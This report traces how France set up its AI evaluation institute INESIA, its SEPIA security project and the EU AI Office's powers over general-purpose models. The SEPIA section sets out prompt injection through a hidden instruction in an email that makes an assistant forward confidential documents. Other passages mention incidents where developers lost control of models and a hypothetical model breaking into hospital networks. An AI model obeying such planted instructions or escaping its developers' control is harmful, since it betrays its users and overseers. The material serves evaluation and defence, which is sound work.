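Canada placed its institute in the federal ministry for industry and research, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. The institute relies heavily on research grants, so much of the technical work takes place outside the government. Grants let it use the expertise of universities without hiring a large laboratory staff, but outside researchers may not be available when the government urgently needs a particular model tested. One example of this approach is the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping advanced AI under control and consistent with human values, which the Canadian and British institutes announced in July 2025. Japan's Cabinet Office put the fund at about 3 billion yen. In 2026 Canada signed a cooperation agreement with Australia.

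### How much the host explains

The Japanese Cabinet Office's plan distinguishes the British and American governments, which built up their own ability to test models, from South Korea and Canada, which relied more on open-source tools and outside researchers. Japan now wants an approach in between, in which companies and researchers help create the benchmarks and the government learns to run the tests.

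The institutes' hosts explain part of the difference. An agency that already advised companies on computer security was well placed to write guides for them, and a laboratory could start with research on testing methods. But the American institute, also a small team inside an agency, tested a model before its release, helped by being in the same country as the leading developers and by working with a much larger British team. Moving the Japanese institute to a different host would therefore not have given it the access or the specialists it lacked.

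The Japanese and South Korean institutes compared their methods at their first joint technical workshop, on 8 and 9 October 2026. About 30 researchers and engineers took part. The Japanese side presented trials in healthcare and robotics, along with its work on data and product assessment. The Korean side presented policy research, model evaluations and its red teaming of multimodal systems. The red-teaming work could be useful to Japan, whose detailed red-teaming example involves only text. The two institutes announced no joint project, and 日本時事新聞 reported no signed agreement or timetable for further work.

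## March 2024 to February 2025: France creates INESIA from existing bodies

France's AI safety institute, the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA), is a partnership between four existing public bodies, steered jointly by two government departments. The Japanese, South Korean and Canadian institutes each have a single host. The French government announced INESIA on 31 January 2025, ten days before the AI summit in Paris. The announcement followed a year of debate in which the main alternative was a single evaluation centre that would later become a regulator.

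### The plan for a centre and then an authority

*Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, a policy note from the French think tank Institut Montaigne, set out this alternative in January 2024. It proposed that the government create an evaluation centre in the first half of the year and that parliament later turn it into an independent authority. The think tank had made similar recommendations in April 2023, before any government had announced an AI safety institute. The United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore had since announced theirs, and the think tank considered France late.

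It recognized that France already had expertise. The national measurement laboratory, LNE, had a team that evaluated AI, and the cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, certified digital products. The data protection authority was advising three AI projects in a "sandbox", where companies can try out a product with a regulator's help. The state had also put nearly €100 million into trustworthy AI for critical systems. But these efforts were poorly coordinated, and none covered testing large general-purpose models. The bodies did not have the staff or money to start this testing.

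The proposed centre would test the most advanced models, coordinate France's position on AI standards and help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Institut Montaigne suggested placing the centre at LNE, which it saw as the French counterpart of NIST, the host of the American institute. Researchers from Inria, the national institute for computer science, and other public laboratories would support the centre. It would need at least ten people to help companies and another 40 to 50 to evaluate models, while LNE had about fifteen AI evaluators at the time.

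The think tank also expected the centre to benefit from an agreement at Bletchley Park that let some governments test models before release. But companies later gave this access mainly to the British and American institutes.

In the second step, the centre would become an independent administrative authority, a French type of public body that acts for the state but does not take orders from ministers. It would continue its earlier work and also supervise general-purpose AI systems directly. Institut Montaigne preferred this to an agency attached to the government, such as ANSSI, because governments want to be at the forefront of AI. If more powerful systems became difficult to build without greater risks, a government might play down the risks and cut back on evaluation.

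The think tank took nuclear safety as its model. France had a nuclear regulator with a budget of €68 million and a separate expert institute with €288 million, so most of the money went to research and evaluation, and the regulator could draw on the results. The think tank admitted the comparison was limited, because France had dedicated infrastructure for nuclear power but not yet for AI.

A French authority would also have had less to supervise than the plan suggested. The AI Act was about to give the EU AI Office the job of evaluating general-purpose models, as the note itself explained.

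### From the AI Commission to the announcement

The government's AI Commission, chaired by Anne Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion, reported in March 2024. It recommended that France and Europe build up public and private capacity to evaluate AI systems, but focused more on investment, skills and computing power, so it could be criticised for giving too little weight to risk. Institut Montaigne's worry about governments that want to lead in AI also applies to a report with these priorities, although the institute had consulted Bouverot for its note.

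On 28 November 2024, the Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques, which advises both chambers of parliament on science and technology, examined a report called *ChatGPT, et après ?* (*Compte rendu n° 198*, 2024). The rapporteurs were Alexandre Sabatou, a member of the National Assembly, and the senators Patrick Chaize and Corinne Narassiguin. Both chambers had asked for the report at the same time, which the office's chairman, Stéphane Piednoir, called a rare procedure.

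The government announced INESIA two months later. Clara Chappaz, the minister responsible for AI and digital affairs, said that the institute would help people understand AI models and use them with confidence, according to Indiplomacy. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) quotes the economy ministry as saying that AI needed tools to guarantee its security if it was to develop and enter sensitive sectors such as medicine, education and industry. This is close to the Commission's view that evaluation helps the economy adopt AI.

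The government also linked the institute to the Seoul Declaration and said it would let France "play a full role" in the international network. France was already a founding member, and INESIA gave it an institute to represent it there. LNE (2025) incorrectly wrote that France was joining the network with the creation of INESIA.

The name does not show whether the government was more interested in safety or security, because the French word *sécurité* can mean either. French officials also use the word to translate "AI safety institute".

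### What the members brought

The six bodies involved have quite different jobs:

| Body | Main job | Role in INESIA |
|---|---|---|
| ANSSI | Cybersecurity of the state and of important organisations | Member |
| Inria | Research in computer science | Member, leads the research programme |
| LNE | Measurement and testing | Member |
| PEReN | Technical expertise for digital regulation | Member |
| SGDSN | Defence and national security, under the prime minister | Joint steering |
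| DGE | Policy on companies, in the economy ministry | Joint steering |

LNE had the longest record of testing AI. By February 2025, according to LNE, it had specialised in measuring AI for more than 15 years and carried out more than 1,500 evaluations, roughly 100 a year, in language processing, image processing and robotics. The laboratory therefore had plenty of practice in designing tests, choosing data for them and comparing systems fairly. But much of this work must have involved systems built for a single task, because large general-purpose models are much more recent. This record does not show that LNE could run something like the British cyberattack simulation.

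ANSSI contributed knowledge of how attackers break into computer systems. During the Paris summit it presented an analysis of AI's cybersecurity risks, on which it had worked with the other three members and foreign partners. ANSSI's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) dates this work to the months before the summit, so most of it took place before INESIA existed. ANSSI is also much larger than LNE's AI team, with 696 staff at the end of 2024 according to SGDSN's *Rapport d'activité 2024*, though most of them presumably had other work.

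Inria brought researchers and links to universities. In Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), Fabien Le Voyer, the director of its AI programme, said that INESIA would have a research programme led by Inria and would involve scientists from across the country. Inria was also preparing a public leaderboard of how well language models perform in French, with one test using questions from the baccalaureate, the French school-leaving exam. The leaderboard would be more useful to French companies choosing a model than to officials assessing the risk of biological weapons, but few foreign institutes would have had a reason to build it.

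PEReN advises French authorities that regulate digital companies. It had already worked with Inria on RegalIA, a project that studies how the algorithms of platforms such as Amazon, Booking.com and Airbnb set prices and rank offers. Researchers often have to infer how these algorithms behave without the companies' help, a problem that testers of closed AI models can also face.

### A wider remit than other institutes

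LNE lists three missions for INESIA: evaluating the reliability and performance of models, making advanced models secure, and supporting regulation. The British and American institutes focused mainly on the first two and on the most capable models. Le Voyer called INESIA's connection to the AI Act a "major difference" from the other institutes in the network.

The French institute was to provide metrics and test methods for Articles 8 to 15 of the act, which set requirements for high-risk AI systems in areas such as transparency, robustness and cybersecurity. Many of these systems are neither generative nor especially advanced. Software that sorts job applications can fall under the rules, for example, but is of little interest to teams testing whether a frontier model could escape its operators' control.

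This remit suited the members, since LNE already tested many kinds of AI and PEReN already worked for regulators. But it also gave a small institute a very large field to cover. INESIA does not enforce the EU AI Act; the EU AI Office and national regulators do that.

### Legal form, money and staff

INESIA has no legal personality. Le Voyer said so, and the government announced that INESIA would bring its members together without creating a new legal structure. INESIA therefore cannot employ people, own equipment or sign contracts in its own name, so one of its members or another public body has to do so.

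According to *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by France's public audit court, the Cour des comptes, the state had set aside €36 million for the evaluation and security of AI models, including the creation of INESIA, under its investment programme France 2030. By 30 June 2025 it had neither committed nor paid out any of this money, and it had not yet chosen a public body to manage it.

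The court listed six other programmes in the same group, ranging from AI chips to energy-saving AI for local authorities. All six had committed their full budgets, but they were older, and had taken between one month and about twenty months from announcement to first commitment. INESIA's five months without money were therefore not unusual for France 2030, but they meant that in its first months the institute relied on whatever staff and funds its members could spare.

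The official accounts of the launch do not name a director or mention any staff of INESIA's own. The two steering departments set its direction, and the people who do the work remain employees of the members. Its size is hard to compare with that of other institutes because it apparently has no employees of its own, and most of its members' many employees never work on AI safety.

### The case for joining existing bodies

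One advantage of using existing bodies was speed. An independent authority would have required a vote in parliament, as Institut Montaigne acknowledged, and France had three new prime ministers in 2024. INESIA needed no new legal structure, so the government could announce it in time for the Paris summit. Another advantage was that the members already worked together. Le Voyer said they had cooperated on AI evaluation for more than a year, and that Inria had had agreements with each of the other three for several years.

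The government argued that France already had the main specialists and only needed to bring them together. The think tank Institut Montaigne largely agreed. It did not want "yet another" public body and proposed gathering scattered expertise inside an existing one. Using existing laboratories and offices should also be cheaper than building new ones, although neither the government nor Institut Montaigne published a cost comparison.

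The design also helps with national security work, because ANSSI and the SGDSN already handle sensitive information. INESIA can therefore study some dangerous capabilities without first building a secure organisation. The SGDSN is also used to coordinating ministries with different priorities. For example, it chairs the committee that examines exports of military equipment, where the foreign, defence and economy ministries all have a say.

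### The case against

Institut Montaigne and the government disagreed mainly about who should be in charge. The think tank wanted a single host, permanent funding and eventual independence from ministers, none of which INESIA had at its launch. Both of INESIA's steering bodies belong to the government, which the think tank had warned against, and one of them, the SGDSN, is also ANSSI's parent body.

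Because the institute has no single head, it also depends on the SGDSN and the DGE agreeing on priorities, and each member has its own management. The Cour des comptes criticised the governance of the national AI strategy as a whole as complex and spread over many bodies. A 2026 Sénat report described the public regulation of AI in France as "particularly complex". Neither criticism was aimed at INESIA specifically, but the institute added another joint arrangement to a field that already involved many bodies.

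Japan's institute has its own director and secretariat, but has still found that answering to many parts of the government slows it down. INESIA apparently started without a director or secretariat of its own, although it had fewer bodies to coordinate.

Competing duties are another problem. ANSSI has to respond to cyberattacks, and its specialists may be unavailable for AI tests during a serious one. The DGE promotes French companies, some of which build the models that INESIA might test. LNE charges for its evaluation services, so it could end up assessing a customer's product. Inria's Karteek Alahari described his institute as a neutral actor that could work with everyone on the security of AI models. That is a fair description of a public research body, but it fits the whole partnership less well.

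A federation may also be less visible than a single institute. Institut Montaigne had wanted one recognised point of contact for companies, officials and foreign governments. INESIA gave its members a common name, but a developer offering access to a model would still need an organisation that could sign the agreement. If LNE or Inria signed, it might be unclear whether the other members could use the model too.

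INESIA's first months give some support to both sides. Its members presented joint work at the summit within two weeks of the announcement, which a new authority could hardly have done. But in November 2025 the Cour des comptes still listed INESIA among the initiatives the government needed to put into practice.

On 30 April 2026 the prime minister announced a national authority for digital affairs and AI, according to a speaker at an Assemblée nationale hearing. The announcement was part of a set of measures against cyber threats to the state's own infrastructure, so the new authority's purpose differed from that of the one the think tank had proposed. The new authority's relationship to INESIA is unclear.

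### Whether INESIA was a European first

Prime Minister François Bayrou called INESIA "une première en Europe" (a first in Europe) in his foreword to the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025). The claim is wrong if Europe includes the United Kingdom, which had announced its institute almost fifteen months earlier.

INESIA can more reasonably be called the first national AI safety institute in the European Union, provided that a partnership without its own legal personality counts as one. The Cour des comptes described France as the only EU country that belonged to the international network and was setting up an AI safety institute. The EU AI Office is older, but it is not a national body.

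## 2025 and 2026: what INESIA does

INESIA published its first work plan in February 2026, a year after the French government created it. Its four members, ANSSI, Inria, LNE and PEReN, had worked on AI evaluation in the meantime but had not set out the institute's main goals. The plan covers 2026 and 2027 and has eleven projects, in three thematic groups and one cross-cutting strand, according to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA* (2026). Most of the projects should produce methods, data or software for testing AI systems. As of November 2026, INESIA appears not to have published its own evaluation of a frontier model.

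### The roadmap

The three groups follow the areas of work in the government's launch announcement, which Decideo reproduced in *Le Gouvernement annonce la création de l’Institut national pour l’évaluation*.

| Group | Planned work |
|---|---|
| Support for regulation | Evaluation tools for regulators; quarterly meetings on the AI Act; a reference library for testing detectors of AI-generated content; SEPIA, on the security of AI products |
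| Systemic risks | Methods for judging systemic risks; evaluation of AI agents; France's place in the international network |
| Performance and reliability | Open challenges on specific evaluation tasks |
| Cross-cutting strand | Monitoring of research and methods; annual scientific meetings; software and hardware for running evaluations |

Much of the roadmap concerns tools that regulators, testing laboratories and researchers could use themselves. That is more practical than the role LeMagIT's *INESIA* (2025) predicted at the launch, which was mainly to give advisory opinions.

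Anne Le Hénanff, the minister responsible for AI and digital affairs, said the roadmap gave INESIA a "clear and ambitious" course. But LeMagIT found no public dates for the most important deliverables, so outsiders will find it hard to tell before the end of 2027 whether a project is late.

The plans for the third group are the least developed. INESIA wants to organise challenges open to participants from France and abroad, but has not settled the tasks. Organisers of such challenges usually publish a task with sample data, then score the entries on data the participants have not seen. This is an inexpensive way to attract outside expertise, but it reveals less about the market as a whole because companies with weak products can choose not to enter.

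The cross-cutting strand supports the other three groups. Its working group is to build and maintain datasets, test scripts and rankings of models and agents, using open-source components. It also has to provide the computers to run the tests. INESIA has no legal personality, so one of its members or another public body will have to buy them.

### Tools for regulators

The first project is to give evaluation tools to the national regulators that will enforce the EU AI Act in France. The government designated at least 16 of them in September 2025. Few are likely to have their own AI testers, and it would be wasteful for each to develop its own methods.

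A regulator examining software that ranks job applications, for example, needs a set of test applications, a way to measure the software's errors and an estimate of how large a difference between groups of applicants could be due to chance. INESIA could supply these once for several regulators to reuse. Each regulator would still decide whether the results breached the law.

When INESIA published the roadmap, the act's rules for high-risk systems such as this one were due to apply on 2 August 2026, less than six months later. The EU has since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. December 2027 is the last month of the roadmap, so INESIA has much more time to prepare the tools. In a more modest project, the economy ministry's DGE updates INESIA's members every three months on how the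 act is being put into practice, which helps them keep up with changes like this one.

### Testing the detectors of AI-generated content

ANSSI and PEReN are to develop an open-source reference library for evaluating detectors, tools that estimate whether a text, image, recording or video came from an AI system. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign manipulation of information online, is to help. LeMagIT expects the evaluations to use public content, probably from social networks. The published description does not specify whether the library will hold software, sample content or both.

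The basic way to test a detector is to run it on items whose origin is known, then count how much AI-generated content it misses and how much human content it wrongly flags. But the detector's practical value also depends on how common AI-generated content is.

A detector might catch 90% of AI-generated posts and wrongly flag 5% of human ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 posts were AI-generated, it would flag 900 correctly and 450 wrongly, so a third of its alarms would be false. If only 100 were AI-generated, it would flag 90 correctly and 495 wrongly, so about 85% of its alarms would be false. If an agency then cited the flagged posts to accuse a foreign government of running a disinformation campaign, most of those posts would have been written by humans.

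This is a good reason to test on material from social networks, where the mix of content is realistic and users have often cropped or compressed the images. However, there may be no way to know who or what made a particular post. The testers could add items they generated themselves, but these would cover only the AI systems they chose. They would also need to update the library regularly, since a detector that recognises images from last year's generators may fail on images from new ones.

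### SEPIA: the security of AI products

SEPIA (*sécurité des produits IA*) is the most concrete of the eleven projects. ANSSI has led it since 2025. Inria and LNE also take part, and they draw on AMIAD, the defence ministry's AI agency, and on the CESTI, the French laboratories that evaluate the security of IT products.

The project covers any AI system that an attacker might target, such as a chatbot with access to a company's files, and cybersecurity software that uses AI, for example to spot intruders in a network. ANSSI already listed the certification of this second kind of product among its main areas of AI work. In SEPIA, testers attack the AI product, whereas in the British test of Claude Mythos Preview the AI model was the attacker.

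#### Cataloguing attacks and remedies

The first step, already under way when the roadmap appeared, is to list the known attacks on AI systems and ways to prevent them or limit the damage. These attacks include poisoning, which means tampering with a model's training data, and prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the model will read.

If an AI assistant reads and answers email, for example, an attacker could send it a message containing a hidden instruction to forward confidential documents. Possible remedies include denying the assistant access to those documents or requiring the user to approve every message it sends. Neither makes the model better at recognising the trick, so a catalogue has to cover the whole product and not only the model.

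ANSSI's *Cybersécurité des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle* proposes a definition of an AI system's cybersecurity to clarify which vulnerabilities and remedies a catalogue should cover. The definition is needed because an AI system can fail in many ways that have nothing to do with attackers.

#### Designing the tests

Next, the project has to turn the catalogue into evaluations and penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system. For the email assistant, the designers would have to decide what the attacker knows, what counts as a successful attack and how many attempts the testers should make.

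The number of attempts matters more than for most ordinary software, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. If a hidden instruction works 1% of the time, a tester who tries it 100 times has only a 63% chance of seeing it work at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. The tester would need 299 attempts to raise the chance to 95%. An attacker can send thousands of emails, so a product that passed a short test might still be easy to exploit.

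Updates are another problem, because a security test applies to the version tested, and the supplier of an AI product may change the underlying model several times a year. The designers will have to decide which changes require a new test. Testing every update may become too expensive, but without any retesting, an old certificate may provide little information about the current product.

#### Handing the tests to outside assessors

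In the last step, outside assessors run the tests. According to LeMagIT, ANSSI will probably certify these assessors, much as it does for other security products. Using outside laboratories would let ANSSI cover many more products than its own specialists could examine. The instructions have to be precise enough that two laboratories reach the same conclusion about the same product. But penetration testing also depends on the tester's ingenuity, and very strict instructions could leave too little room for it.

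In August 2026 ANSSI invited bids for a second opinion on SEPIA's approach to its future evaluations, according to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026). The agency was then receiving many requests to assess products and systems that use AI. Asking for a review at this stage was sensible, because a mistake in the method would later spread to every laboratory that used it. The tender suggests that ANSSI had not yet settled the method halfway through the first year of the roadmap.

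### Systemic risks and agents

The EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The roadmap's second group begins with a project to "objectify" these risks, meaning to base judgements about them on independent evidence. INESIA's members plan to identify the most relevant research, list and assess ways to reduce the risks, and build datasets for testing.

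LeMagIT presents the project as a counterweight to developers' analyses, since companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have written their own methods for judging the risks of their models. Researchers and companies such as the French firm Giskard offer a more neutral view of some problems, including the manipulation of information. For the most serious risks, which LeMagIT lists as cyberattacks and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats, outsiders generally have to accept the developers' word, although the British and American institutes have tested some models themselves. France has no control over which models those institutes test and may not see the most sensitive results.

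The planned work is mostly preparation. INESIA can review research and compare safeguards without access to any unreleased model. The datasets would let it test any model it can send questions to, though it could hardly publish questions about biological weapons as openly as the library for detectors. The published plans do not commit INESIA to testing any particular model.

The second project in this group applies the same approach to AI agents. An agent that books travel or repairs software takes many steps, and a mistake in one can affect all the later ones, so a dataset of questions is not enough to test it. Testers also need a simulated environment and a record of everything the agent does in it. Representatives of the international network consider agents a major challenge for evaluators. The hardware and software in the cross-cutting strand will probably matter more for this project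 than for any other.

A third project is meant to strengthen France's place in the network, and INESIA may share its results on systemic risks and agents with the other members. At a meeting in Bonn on 17 July 2026, the French and German governments agreed that their bodies for evaluating the most advanced models, including INESIA and the German AI Safety and Security Institute, would cooperate more closely. They also want to strengthen the expertise of the EU AI Office, according to Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026). Their declaration specified no joint projects or funding. The article still called INESIA a "future" institute almost eighteen months after its launch, which suggests that it was not very visible even to the French technology press.

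### Inria's research programme

In September 2026 Inria announced a €13.5 million research programme called *Évaluation de l'IA*. It aims to evaluate the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). The funding comes from France 2030, which Inria's *French Program Agency for Digital Science and Technology* (2025) describes as a five-year, €54 billion investment plan. Inria runs the programme as the state's "programme agency" for digital technology, coordinating national research as well as doing its own.

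The idea for the funded programme is older than INESIA. Shortly after the Seoul summit of May 2024, Inria and LNE signed a framework agreement to set up a programme of the same name. LeMagIT described its purpose as guiding research on the evaluation of AI risks, creating tests and providing the infrastructure to run them. The funded programme launched more than two years after the agreement. In that time, the systems to be tested changed considerably, and agents became much more important.

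LNE is therefore the programme's original partner, although LaLIST's short notice of the 2026 launch does not name any partners or mention INESIA. The connection to INESIA is still fairly clear, because Inria was supposed to lead INESIA's research programme and the new programme covers the same subject. The new programme could supply the longer-term research behind the roadmap's tools, such as work on how to tell whether a test measures what its designers intended.

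Inria now has €13.5 million dedicated to this research, but it is less clear whether the money comes from the €36 million that the state had set aside for AI evaluation and INESIA. If it does, it accounts for three-eighths of that budget.

### What INESIA has published

There appears to be no French counterpart to the British report on Mythos Preview. INESIA does not appear to have published a test of its own that gives a frontier model's score, the number of attempts and the test conditions, and SEPIA does not appear to have published results for a named product.

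INESIA's members have produced other work, including ANSSI's analysis of AI's cybersecurity risks for the Paris summit. That analysis describes threats but does not experiment on a model. ANSSI has also published recommendations on how organisations can secure the generative AI systems they use. Both are useful, but neither shows whether INESIA can test a frontier model.

The gap may have innocent explanations. The roadmap is less than a year old, its first projects concern methods, and INESIA's members have other duties. They may also have carried out tests that they cannot publish for national security reasons. But the minister said in February 2026 that France was giving itself the means to evaluate "the most advanced systems", and there are no public results yet by which to judge this claim.

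### Sportisse on access to models

At a press conference in November 2026, Inria's head, Bruno Sportisse, gave another reason why evaluation is difficult. He said that evaluators depend on developers for information, and that developers have little reason to share it with an evaluator who has nothing to offer them (Alliancy, *L’Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l’urgence*).

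Sportisse wants public researchers to develop their own criteria and test benches first. Developers would then have a reason to talk to them, because they could learn something useful about their models from the results. This requires scientific and technical credibility, and closer relations with the companies. According to Alliancy, evaluation will remain unrealistic if developers refuse to share information such as a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine its behaviour. When asked which criteria he would use, Sportisse named none and referred to the international AI safety report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

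The experience of other institutes gives his argument some support. British and American government testers helped Anthropic improve its defences, so it benefited from giving them access. Good tests may persuade a developer to cooperate, but they do not oblige it to continue. Anthropic later withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from pre-release testing by the British institute, which probably had the strongest testing programme of any national institute.

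The emphasis on weights is also debatable. INESIA could repeat something like the British cyberattack simulation without a copy of the weights, as long as it had permission to run the model many times, ideally with some safeguards switched off. The weights would allow deeper study, such as retraining the model to see which abilities its safeguards conceal, or examining its internal calculations. However, anyone who obtained a copy could run the model without the developer's control, so a company is more likely to refuse this request than any other.

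INESIA needs good tests to gain access to the most capable models, but it is hard to develop those tests without access. It could first refine its methods on open-weight models, like the one in the Japanese cyber test, and publish the results. It could then approach the developers of closed models with evidence of what it can do.

Sportisse's argument is harder to reconcile with the roadmap's preference for open-source tools. If INESIA publishes a complete test, developers can run it themselves and have less need to talk to INESIA. The questions may also end up in a model's training data, which would make its later scores misleading. INESIA could publish its software and methods and keep some test questions private. Regulators and researchers would still benefit from the tools, and developers would have a reason to come to INESIA for the private questions.

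## 2024 to 2026: the EU AI Office and the national bodies

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models, while national authorities supervise most products that companies build with them. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls this a "hybrid enforcement model". INESIA cannot fine a company or order it to hand over a model, so its influence under the act depends on helping the bodies that have these powers.

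The Commission set up the EU AI Office in January 2024, a few months before the EU adopted the AI Act. The office is part of the Commission and not a separate agency, so its legal powers are the Commission's powers.

### Models and systems

The act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. GPT-6 Astra is a model, while a chatbot or a recruitment tool that runs on it is a system. All providers of general-purpose models must document them and give certain information to the companies that build on them. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Only the Commission can enforce these duties, and it must entrust the work to the AI Office, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 88*.

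National regulators called market surveillance authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing the AI Act for AI systems sold or used in their country. If a French company sells recruitment software in France, a French regulator supervises the software, even if it runs on an American model.

There are exceptions, which the EU rewrote in July 2026. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office alone supervises a system if the same company or group developed both the system and its underlying model, as with OpenAI's chatbot. The office also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. But national authorities still supervise some sensitive systems, including those for critical infrastructure and the courts, even when one company developed both the system and the model.

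A national authority may need information about a model to finish investigating a high-risk product. If it has tried and failed to get this information, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. An authority can also ask the office to investigate a system the office supervises. The office then has up to four months to announce whether it will use its powers, and must give reasons if it refuses.

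The AI Office can also send inspectors to check the systems it supervises. Their powers, listed in *Article 75a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include entering business premises in the EU, copying records and sealing rooms. These powers do not extend to models, for which the act has separate rules.

### What the AI Office can demand from model providers

Providers of general-purpose models had to comply with their duties from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. During that year, the AI Office received information from the companies and held "technical compliance dialogues" about how they assessed and reduced risks. The Commission says these dialogues remain the "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where talking is not enough (*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*). Most of the relevant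 providers have signed a code of practice on how to meet their duties.

#### Information

The European Commission can request the documents that the act requires a provider to keep, along with anything else it needs to check whether the provider has complied. Under *Article 91*, it must explain the purpose of its request, set a deadline and warn the provider of the fines for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers.

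#### Evaluation

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for two purposes. The office can check whether the provider is complying with the act if the information it has requested is insufficient. It can also investigate the systemic risks of one of the most capable models, even if it does not suspect the provider of breaking the law. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states.

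The detailed rules took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the power itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows testers to demand a model's source code, its weights and access to the computers that run it, as well as the ability to send it questions. The access can include everything the provider's own employees have, and more if the evaluation requires it. The provider must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the tests.

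The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the testers do. Otherwise, a company could learn the test questions from its logs and train the next version of its model on them.

These rules give the Commission a legal right to the access that Inria's head, Bruno Sportisse, hoped French researchers could get by making themselves useful to developers. But the Commission also needs people who know what to do with a model's weights.

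#### Restrictions and fines

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request measures to reduce a systemic risk once an evaluation has raised serious and well-supported concern about it. The Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine providers that refuse these requests. A provider can instead offer its own measures in a dialogue with the AI Office, and the Commission can make these commitments binding.

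Fines can reach 3% of a provider's global annual turnover. Before imposing one, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The provider can also see the evidence against it, with some protection for other companies' secrets. The Commission normally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each new step in the investigation restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

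This procedure is too slow for an emergency, so the Commission can order temporary measures before it formally opens a case, including stopping a provider from putting a model on the market. To order them, it needs evidence of urgency, a risk of serious damage and an initial finding that the provider has probably broken the act.

### The scientific panel and the testing facilities

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office on how to evaluate and classify models, and also supports national authorities. The Commission appoints the experts, most of whom are academics, for renewable two-year terms.

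The panel's strongest tool is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or qualifies as a model with systemic risk. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* requires a simple majority of the panel's members, so at least 31 of the 60 must agree. An alert must identify a contact at the provider and give the panel's facts and reasons, which the experts may gather themselves. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows, but does not oblige, the Commission to use its powers to investigate. The panel can ask the Commission to demand missing information from the provider.

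According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. The members also discussed AI systems that improve themselves and how far people can still monitor what models are doing. An EU law from 2024 could hardly cover these subjects in detail, so the office needs advisers who follow them closely.

On 31 July 2026, the European Commission opened a complaints channel for businesses that build products on another company's model and believe the model's provider has broken the rules (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). These businesses use the models daily and may notice faults before official testers do.

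Article 84 of the act provides for another source of expertise, the "Union AI testing support structures". The Commission designates these facilities to test AI for market surveillance authorities, develop new test methods and give independent technical advice. They would be most useful to countries whose regulators have no laboratory of their own. France's measurement laboratory, LNE, already does similar work and would be an obvious candidate, but it is unclear whether it has sought the role.

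### How a national institute can take part

The act does not give AI safety institutes a role by name, but a national institute can take part in this system in several ways.

| Route | What the institute contributes | INESIA's part so far |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser to national regulators | Test methods, software and advice | In its roadmap for 2026 and 2027 |
| Evaluator for the Commission | Tests of a model, using the Commission's right to access | Unclear |
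| Experts on the scientific panel | Advice and votes on alerts | Three French members, but no established link to INESIA |
| Testing support structure | Laboratory work for several countries | Unclear |
| International network | Shared methods and joint tests | Represents France |

#### Adviser to national regulators

INESIA's clearest role is to advise the French regulators. It promises them evaluation tools in its roadmap, but there is little public evidence that it has delivered any. LeMagIT notes that France was late in choosing the regulators, so they are also new to the job.

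#### Evaluator for the Commission

Working for the Commission would give French testers much better access to models. The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can find them through an open call or a standing list, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or buy the work through public procurement. INESIA has no legal personality, so any contract would have to go to one of its members.

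The members would then have to satisfy the Commission that they are independent. The Commission considers whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. LNE sells evaluation services to companies, so it might have to explain its work for some of them. The rules also allow providers to object, and an American developer could argue that the French economy ministry, which helps steer INESIA, promotes the developer's French competitors. The rules do not exclude every expert with a past contract, and the Commission makes the final decision.

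Experts also need adequate security to protect the secrets they will see. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, could probably meet this requirement more easily than most universities.

#### Experts on the panel

Three members of the scientific panel are French, the most the rules allow for one nationality. They are Céline Castets-Renard, Raja Chatila and Tom David. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, so even an employee of Inria would not speak there for INESIA or the French government. An institute can still benefit from a colleague on the panel who knows how the AI Office works, as long as the colleague respects its confidentiality rules.

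#### The international network

The EU and France have separate seats in the international network, so the AI Office and INESIA can discuss test methods there as equals, and France can argue for a different method than the AI Office prefers. Under the act, however, the Commission has the final say on models.

But the network gives INESIA no right to the information the office collects from companies. The act's confidentiality rules limit what the office can pass on, and the network includes governments outside the EU.

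### An example: French experts find a dangerous capability

Suppose that researchers at Inria discover that a model already on the EU market can break into hospital networks with little human help. An American company developed both the model and the chatbot through which the public uses it. INESIA's members, the French regulators and the Commission would have very different powers:

| Action | INESIA's members | French regulators | AI Office and Commission |
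|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information about the model | No | Only through the AI Office | Yes |
| Test the model | With public or voluntary access, or as experts for the Commission | When examining a product they supervise | Yes, with access they can demand |
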